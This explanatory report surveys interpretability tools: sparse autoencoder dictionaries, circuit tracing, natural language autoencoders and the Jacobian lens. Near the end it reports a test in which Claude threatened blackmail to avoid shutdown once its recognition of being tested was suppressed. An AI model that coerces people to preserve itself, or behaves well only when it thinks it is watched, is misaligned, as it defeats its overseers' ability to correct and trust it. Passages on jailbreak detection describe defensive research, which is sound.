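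In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offered a partial rebuttal. Instead of using Neuronpedia's labels, Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured how often each feature fired in each post and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They then dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as poorly as before.

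Wu and colleagues started from a concept and checked whether the dictionary could produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead started from the features that best matched some common topic, so their result shows that good steering features exist, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

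### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built Gemma Scope, tested its own dictionaries on the practical task of detecting harmful user requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used layer 20 of the conversation-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that weigh every entry of an activation vector, and compared them with classifiers that used only a few SAE features.

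The training set had 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, extra text meant to get past a model's refusals. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks absent from the training set. The team expected the SAE classifiers to do better on this second set, because a classifier with only a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

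The linear probe generalized better instead, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A classifier with one SAE feature could not fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features did well on new examples from the same sources but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE's features did not capture all of the useful information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar set than one trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" is too vague to break into a few distinct parts.

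The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. It kept SAEs as one tool among others, and Google still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison over many datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, its SAE classifiers rarely won, and did so mainly when the training labels contained many errors. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they were "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare with.

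### Can benchmarks tell a good dictionary from a bad one?

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a standard set of eight measures for comparing dictionaries. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, and also scored some Gemma Scope dictionaries. One measure, sparse probing, tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. Another, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender, turns off the gender features, and tests whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions.

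Before SAEBench, most developers judged a new SAE design by how well it rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues found that this did not reliably predict the benchmark's other scores. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but scored best on five measures. Larger dictionaries rebuilt activations better and had clearer labels, but their absorption scores were worse, though only slightly so for Matryoshka SAEs. Simple methods that don't use SAEs did better than the SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

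A year later, one of the benchmark's creators checked its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). The paper scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise. The best version of sparse probing varied by 0.2 percent. The score for targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether turning off one class's features harms only that class, averaged 0.094 and varied by 23 percent. Two dictionaries would need to differ by 0.083 on this measure before anyone could trust the difference.

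Chanin also found that, at some settings, dictionaries scored lower on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal the longer they trained, and advises against using either metric to evaluate SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs had led on both, so part of their advantage in the 2025 results is now doubtful. The audit did not cover their advantage on absorption, the flaw Google adopted them to reduce.

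*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the usual measures can detect a dictionary that has barely learned anything. It compares normal SAEs with SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values during training, for example by keeping every feature direction close to a random vector. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on the clarity of their features, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

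Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Real language models are less neatly structured, so the percentages may not carry over, but the results show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the right features.

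Most of these results come from the first Gemma Scope or from dictionaries that the testers trained themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also covers Gemma Scope 2, but it tests how well dictionaries rebuild activations on Wikipedia text, which is weak evidence of how well they work on practical tasks.

### Why features make a poor shared vocabulary

Researchers could share findings more easily if each feature number had one agreed meaning. Three known flaws hinder this, and Gemma Scope has clear examples of two of them.

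*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports feature splitting among features that respond to a word's first letter. In one 16,384-feature dictionary at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 7112 responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 to those that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to understand, so the split does little harm. But a team using this dictionary can't match its results one to one with those of a team whose dictionary has a single "starts with L" feature.

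Feature absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary for layer 3 of the same model, feature 6510 looks like a good detector for words that start with S, but it stays off for the word "short". Feature 1085, which responds to forms of that word, is active instead. The direction of feature 1085 contains about a fifth as much "starts with S" information as the direction of feature 6510. But on "short", feature 1085 is about five times as active as feature 6510 usually is, so the model gets about the same amount of that information. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of feature 1085's direction, turning the feature off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

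Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones. In absorption, a feature that seems to stand for something, such as words starting with a given letter, fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. If the feature stood for deception instead of a letter, the missing cases could be the important ones.

Separate training runs also produce partly different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, then paired features between runs as closely as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its two features pointed in nearly the same direction. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30 percent of features were shared. With smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M, 42 percent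 were. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of a run's features appeared in no other run.

The unshared features are often meaningful. One run on Pythia-160M produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label was a good predictor of when it fired. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A concept missing from one published dictionary may therefore appear in another trained the same way.

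Google's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one random seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope. Some of the similarity between features in neighboring layers may therefore come from the dictionaries' shared initialization.

### How dictionaries age

Developers replace their models quickly. Google went from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4 in less than two years, so both Gemma Scope collections now cover older models.

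Researchers have nevertheless kept using the old dictionaries to study methods. *SAEBench* used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in 2025, and Korznikov and colleagues, Chanin, and several others used it in 2026. For comparing methods, an old model that many people have already measured is more useful than a new one.

A dictionary's feature labels can change after release even if the dictionary itself doesn't. In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced new labels for many existing Gemma Scope features in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. The labels were written with a procedure it had designed for newer reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The listed updates cover 26 of the more than 400 dictionaries in the collection, and those 26 hold about 1.6 million features. Neuronpedia also added feature pages for three layers of Gemma 2 27B.

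The refresh covers three of the four places in Gemma that Wu and colleagues had tested. Repeating *AxBench* with the new labels could change the SAE scores even though every number in the dictionaries is the same. Researchers who publish results that rely on labels therefore need to state when they downloaded the labels.

Methods change too. An SAE treats each feature as a straight direction, but some of a model's internal representations seem to lie along curves. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how a model represents a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. When the activations were pushed in a straight line from a distribution centered on 300 toward one centered on 700, the model's predictions had spread out far too widely by the time they centered on 500. When the activations followed the curve instead, the predictions kept their shape as the center moved.

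*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) extends the idea to two dimensions. The paper assigns arbitrary words to the points of a graph, prompts a model with a random walk through them, and fits a curved surface to the activations. It then uses the surface to move the model's predictions along one dimension of the graph with little effect on the other. A list of straight directions can approximate such a surface only in pieces.

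Other researchers break up the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that can produce attribution graphs, as cross-layer transcoders do, and can also split attention layers into parts with separate functions. According to the paper, the method will probably need more work for larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) also tries to make this approach scale. None of these methods has replaced SAEs yet, but a dictionary that a company keeps private today may be in a format that researchers no longer prefer in a few years.

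### What open dictionaries are still good for

The negative results mostly concern tasks where the researcher can describe the target in advance and collect examples of it. SAEs don't need such examples, so they can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. While preparing an experiment, Smith and colleagues found that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed the data, which also helped the linear probes that later outperformed the SAEs.

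A 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), states this division of labor in its title: *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. SAEs aren't the only way to make such discoveries, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without them. But an open dictionary makes the search easy, and it doesn't have to be trained on the model under study. Smith and colleagues suggest exploring a dataset with Gemma 2's dictionaries before using that dataset to train something for a larger model. A developer could do this for a closed model too.

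Open dictionaries also support work on circuits. On Neuronpedia, users can make attribution graphs for the same Gemma 2 2B prompt with Google's transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders from the Anthropic Fellows program, then compare them. Giuseppe Birardi used the site's graphs to test a method that groups related features automatically. On prompts about US state capitals, Birardi found that features in early layers were more general and those in later layers specialized in producing particular words.

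Released dictionaries give new SAE designs a baseline. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, reports scores for Gemma Scope dictionaries next to those for its own SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Students can type a sentence into Neuronpedia and see which features respond. They will soon notice, as Smith and colleagues did, that many of these features don't match a clear explanation.

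The criticism depended on open release. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma because it already had public dictionaries, and Chanin could run the same dictionary five times because anyone can download it. Outsiders cannot check a private dictionary this way, so its owner's claims are harder to trust.

### What outsiders lose when a laboratory withholds a dictionary

If the host model is open, outsiders can replace much of what a private dictionary does by training their own on relatively little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were only modestly worse at reconstruction, and they scored similarly on many other measures. By comparison, each Gemma Scope dictionary was trained on at least 4 billion tokens.

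But few individual features match. In one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of features after 5 million training tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million, closely matched those of the version trained on 500 million. Checking a claim about a particular feature therefore still requires the original weights, however old they are.

Outsiders can't train a replacement dictionary for a closed model, and they can't use most of the simpler methods either. Linear probes and difference in means need the model's activations, and weight decomposition needs its weights. Of the methods that beat SAEs in *AxBench*, only prompting works through an ordinary chat service. A laboratory's dictionary for a closed model becomes much less useful once the laboratory retires the model. Access to activations, by contrast, would be useful for every new model and method.

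Data and know-how also stay useful longer than a dictionary does. Chat data improved Google's SAE classifiers, and tagged forum posts gave Jørgensen and Hansen better labels for features that Google had published two years earlier. Smith and colleagues reported that several ways of adapting dictionaries to chat, including training from scratch, worked about equally well. They recommended training an existing dictionary further on a small amount of chat data, which saves other teams from repeating the comparison for each new model.

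## How do outsiders get to use methods developed on closed models?

The procedure for making and using a feature dictionary works with many models, although each dictionary works with only one host model. A laboratory can therefore develop a procedure on its own closed model, publish it, and release software that applies it to open models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this several times since 2025. The main example is circuit tracing, a method for finding which features led a model to a particular output.

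### From Claude to an open library

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). A companion paper used it to study nine behaviors of Haiku, such as planning rhymes and refusing harmful requests.

Anthropic published the algorithm, advice on training, and the code for a simplified version of its graph viewer, but not the features it had trained for Claude, which numbered up to 30 million. For outsiders working on open models, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a suitable set of features would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B.

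The method built on public research. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already traced links between transcoder features in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), and Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same.

Two months later, Anthropic released a free library called circuit-tracer that makes these graphs for open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in the Anthropic Fellows program, mentored by two of the method's inventors. Decode Research built the version that runs on Neuronpedia. For Gemma 2 2B, the library used transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope, so outsiders could try Anthropic's method on that model without training anything.

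### How circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing starts by replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, so the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature values at layer $\ell'$. When these predictions replace every MLP, small errors build up from layer to layer. Even with 10 million features, the altered 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

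The researchers can remove this gap for one prompt at a time. They run the original model, record how far each MLP's real output differs from the prediction, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values recorded in that run. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and normalization factors rescale the activations before each part of the model uses them. On that prompt, the altered model gives exactly the same output as the original.

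With attention and normalization fixed, direct effects are linear, so doubling one feature doubles its contribution to another. The graph represents each contribution as an edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t*. For transcoders that each cover a single layer, its weight is:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \mathbf{d}_s^{\top} J\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

$a_s$ is the source feature's value on this prompt, $\mathbf{d}_s$ is the direction it adds to the model's activations, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the direction the target feature responds to. The matrix *J* describes how the frozen attention layers and the residual stream carry information from the source to the target. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its weight sums one such term for each layer it writes to before the target.

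The edges into a feature add up to its raw score, apart from any constant offset. Suppose a feature receives 8 × 0.5 = 4 from one source, 3 × (−1) = −3 from another, and 2 from an error term. Its raw score is 3, so it is active if its threshold is below 3. The software can calculate all the edges into one feature with a single backward pass through the model.

The finished graph contains the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot explain what produced them. A researcher tracing a path backward from the output therefore has to stop at any error term it reaches.

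Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other node, through paths of any length, is:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Researchers then read example texts for the remaining features and group similar features by hand into "supernodes", such as one for features about Texas.

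A graph describes the altered model, which may work differently inside from the original even when their outputs match. Researchers therefore test the graph by changing feature values in the original model. When attention stays fixed, changing one feature is almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next, because the prediction and the effect follow from the same linear calculation. The useful test is whether the change carries on to later features and the output. Ameisen and colleagues turned off features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Predictions were much less accurate many layers after the change.

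### How much of the computation a graph covers

Two scores measure how much of a model's computation the features capture. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through features, without starting at an error term:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{I_{\text{tokens}}}{I_{\text{tokens}} + I_{\text{errors}}}$$

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node *t*, it takes the share of input that comes from tokens or features instead of error terms, and weights that share by the node's influence on the output, $I_t$:

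$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of the node's input that comes from error terms. If every node gets 20 percent of its input from error terms, completeness is 0.8. But a path from a token through two features to the output has three links, so only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 of the influence gets through without passing through an error term.

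Longer paths lower the replacement score, which is a reason to prefer cross-layer transcoders. On one short prompt about patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues measured similar completeness with cross-layer and single-layer transcoders (0.80 and 0.78), but a higher replacement score with cross-layer ones (0.61 versus 0.37). On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer features and 3.7 with single-layer ones, because the single-layer paths went through features for the same concept in successive layers.

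Researchers now use the scores outside Anthropic's original setting. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), for example, reports that both scores rose as conversations got longer. Neither score measures whether people have understood the features correctly. Low coverage can also make a graph useless. When Claude refused a scrambled request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

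### Finding the capital of the state containing Dallas

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could first work out that the state is Texas and then recall Austin, or it could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Anthropic had found features for Texas on the path from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer*, using a set of 2.5 million cross-layer features.

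They generated a graph for the Dallas prompt, read the example texts for its features, and found a group of features about Texas that led to "Austin". They then made a second graph for the same question about Oakland, which contained features for California. To test whether these features determined the answer, they returned to the Dallas prompt and, in layers 16 to 21, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The table lists the five most likely next words before and after the change.

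| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 0.303 |
| San | not in the top five | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not in the top five |
| Fort | 0.036 | not in the top five |

Gemma now gave the capital of California, which is good evidence that it works out the state as a separate step. But the changes to the features were large. Ameisen and colleagues say they, too, often had to push features well past zero or far above their usual values, and chose these strengths by trial and error. They suspect the features capture only part of the mechanism. The Gemma graph also contains shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine both routes.

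Reproducing the graph and the experiment takes little equipment. *Circuit-tracer* runs Gemma 2 2B on a free Google Colab processor with 15 gigabytes of memory, and Neuronpedia runs it in a web browser. Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. The *circuit-tracer* package page now lists transcoders for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

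### What five organizations found when they compared results

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint study of the method on open models. By then there were three new implementations: circuit-tracer, a library called Attribute that EleutherAI had released, and a version Goodfire had built for its own use.

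Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the new versions reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though they had gaps and some features nobody could interpret. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features for the ends of clauses, which the model uses to make sense of ambiguous sentence openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Goodfire studied how GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended close to 11. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, which works better than chance but often gives the wrong answer. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help. An earlier study using other methods had described the computation differently, and Lindsey and colleagues think the transcoders'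 tendency to learn narrow features probably explains the difference.

The group also compared ways of training transcoders, mostly on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders usually got better replacement scores than single-layer ones with the same number of parameters, but the gap was not dramatic. That is useful to outsiders because single-layer transcoders take much less memory to train.

Adding the skip connections that Google later used in Gemma Scope 2 reduced the transcoders' errors but did not improve replacement scores on GPT-2, although it gave a small advantage on Llama 3.2 1B. The group then trained transcoders further to make the altered model's predictions match the original's more closely. This reduced the KL divergence between the predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

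Lindsey and colleagues describe three failures of the method itself. Transcoders can "shatter" a smooth structure into separate pieces. For example, other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show a lookup table of features for particular combinations of digits. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. And many graphs have so many error terms that nobody can trace the important steps.

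Outsiders work mainly with small models, so the behaviors they study are often less interesting than those in Haiku. Even so, Neuronpedia users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the study. The study also reports practical lessons that would take a lot of work to rediscover. For example, storing the activations of 1 billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes, but the group found that training works nearly as well without the shuffled storage that laboratories normally use.

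### Adding attention and other extensions

Circuit tracing holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why a model attended to one word instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", but the graph shows only that this word appeared earlier. It omits the more interesting step, that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. The graph for a question about the end of World War II shows that information flowed from option B, but not how Claude identified 1945 as the correct answer.

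Anthropic extended its method to attention in 2025, but nobody had reproduced that work on open models at the time of the joint study. By April 2026, the research group OpenMOSS had its own version, and Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could run it on Qwen3-1.7B. This version replaces the MLPs and also replaces the attention layers with a sparse component called Lorsa. Users can now open the Dallas graph with attention included and see, for each Lorsa feature, which features at the two positions caused the model to attend from one position to the other.

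Other researchers have extended the method without access to Claude. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses newly trained transcoders to apply it to a Gemma 3 model that takes images as well as text. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a separate open library for training cross-layer transcoders and making graphs.

Several groups are trying to automate the slow work of grouping features. Birardi's method, from *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), produces smaller graphs, with scores of about 0.54 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group features. So far it covers 15 reference graphs for one model, and it does not use a feature's layer or position in the prompt.

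### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic released a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector **h** in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes the rebuilding error small:

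$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

The design resembles an SAE, with a piece of text in place of the list of active features. The verbalizer (AV) and the reconstructor (AR) both start as copies of the host model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first, so the researchers train it to reproduce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that led to each activation. They then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that let the reconstructor closely approximate the original activation. The finished autoencoders explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, up from 30 to 40 percent after the first stage.

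The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right and claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more reliable.

Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of an activation from a half-finished poem, converted both versions back into vectors, and steered the model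 along the difference. This changed the model's rhyme about half the time.

Outsiders received the training code, finished autoencoders for several popular open models, and a Neuronpedia page where they can try the autoencoders and submit their own. The finished models are valuable because each verbalizer is as large as its host model, which makes training one expensive. For the same reason, releasing the Claude versions would mean giving away a slightly altered copy of Claude. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a very similar design at about the same time.

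### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, released in July 2026, produces a list of words instead of sentences. For every word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. Here it describes how changes at layer $\ell$ affect the model's final layer, averaged over many examples. As *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes it, the lens applies this matrix, then the model's own last two steps, normalization and conversion into word scores:

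$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar{J}_{\ell}\,\mathbf{h}_{\ell})$$

The matrix $W_U$ converts the model's final activations into a score for each word. A researcher can also apply it to the activations at each layer and read the highest-scoring words, without training a dictionary or labeling any features.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments on Claude. When researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the word "spider" appeared partway through the layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. After they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed the strongest patterns of this kind, Claude could still write fluently and recall facts from a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero.

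The lens takes little enough computing power for individuals to use. Anthropic released code, and the *Jacobian Lens* page on Hugging Face provides ready-made lenses under the MIT license. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets visitors try the spider question on a Qwen model. *JLence* is a reimplementation in a few hundred lines of code, written from the method's description. It has been run on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory, using Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. By October 2026, Neuronpedia was offering an improved version of the lens, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

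### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can view the interactive graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published for Claude Haiku, along with thousands of pages showing which texts activate its features. But they cannot trace a new prompt, change a feature that Anthropic did not change, or look for a counterexample. Sending Claude questions tests only its behavior.

Experiments on open models test the method and show what those models do, but they are weaker evidence about Claude. The Dallas result on Gemma makes it more plausible that Haiku also works out the state first, but a failure on Gemma would not have refuted that claim, because a smaller model may lack a mechanism that a larger one has. The title of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study that uses circuit-tracer, suggests that this is true of planning, so Haiku might plan its rhymes even if small open models do not.

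Anthropic sometimes invites outside experts to examine its work. For the Jacobian lens, it published commentaries by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues (2026). Dehaene and Naccache based theirs on several exchanges with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings, but on an open-weight model.

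Outsiders' lack of access to a model's activations matters most for claims about safety. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never did so. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Claude read the emails. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activation patterns behind those words, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on recognizing a test. Outsiders can give Claude the same scenario and observe its behavior, but they can't repeat the suppression experiment without access to its activations.

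## What do interpretability companies sell, and what do they give away?

Anthropic earns its money from Claude, so it can publish a circuit-tracing library without giving away its product. Goodfire has no language model to sell and earns its money by helping other organizations understand and change their models, so it could have charged for almost anything it releases.

Since 2024, Goodfire has offered a public demo, a hosted service, downloadable dictionaries and a paid research agent. In February 2026 it deprecated the demo and the hosted service, which usually means a developer has stopped supporting a product and may switch it off. Researchers who had built on them could keep some parts of their work but not others.

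| Date | Release | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Research preview for Llama 3 8B | A chat website with adjustable features |
| December 2024 | Ember | A hosted API for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B |
| January 2025 | Dictionaries for the same two models | Weights to download |
| April 2025 | Two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1 | Weights, example texts and a training dataset |
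| Spring 2026 | Silico | Access to a research agent |

### The research preview

Visitors to the preview chatted with Llama 3 8B while an SAE at layer 19 recorded which features were active. They could turn features up or down and see how the answers changed. Goodfire argued that people learn what a technique can and can't do only by using it, and that most earlier interpretability work had reached the public as papers or feature browsers.

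A dictionary has far too many features for a visitor to try them all, so the site had to suggest some. It did this by working backward from each word the model produced. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, before it picks one. Goodfire took the logit of the chosen word, $\pi_t$, subtracted the average logit of all words, $\bar{\pi}$, and calculated how much this difference would change if a feature rose slightly. With $h_{p,i}$ as the value of feature *i* at token *p*, the feature's score is:

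$$S_i = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial\,(\pi_t - \bar{\pi})}{\partial h_{p,i}}$$

The site showed the features with the highest scores. Subtracting the average logit gives a score of zero to features that raise every logit equally. For example, if the model chose "Paris", a feature that adds 2 to every logit scores zero, while one that adds 2 only to "Paris" scores almost 2. Goodfire also tried ranking features by their largest effect at any single token, but adding up the effects over all tokens was much more reliable.

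Goodfire based each slider's range on $h_{\max}$, the feature's strongest activation in the texts it used for labeling. Users could set a feature anywhere between $-h_{\max}$ and $h_{\max}$. The SAE never produces negative values, but a negative setting let users block a feature.

Steering some features changed the answers reliably, while steering others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Goodfire guessed that the model builds some features up over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would capture only the part written so far, so steering would change that part and later layers would add the rest as usual.

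### Ember

On December 23, 2024, Goodfire turned this demo into Ember, a service that other programs could use. Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and their dictionaries on its own computers, and developers sent requests through a software package. Developers could look up features by label, check which ones were active on a text, and change them while the model wrote. To get shorter answers, for example, a developer could find a feature for conciseness and turn it up.

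Choosing by hand which features to adjust, and by how much, is hard with a 70-billion-parameter model, so Ember had a mode called Auto Steer. The user described the behavior they wanted in a short prompt, and Ember chose the features and the adjustments.

Ember could also steer a model only when a chosen condition was met. In one demonstration, Goodfire turned up the model's refusal feature whenever it detected a pattern of features that appears during jailbreaks. According to Goodfire, this made the model far more resistant to jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, a public test set, with no loss of speed or quality on other requests. This defense depends on accurate detection, and Google's researchers later found that simple linear probes detect harmful requests more reliably than SAE features do.

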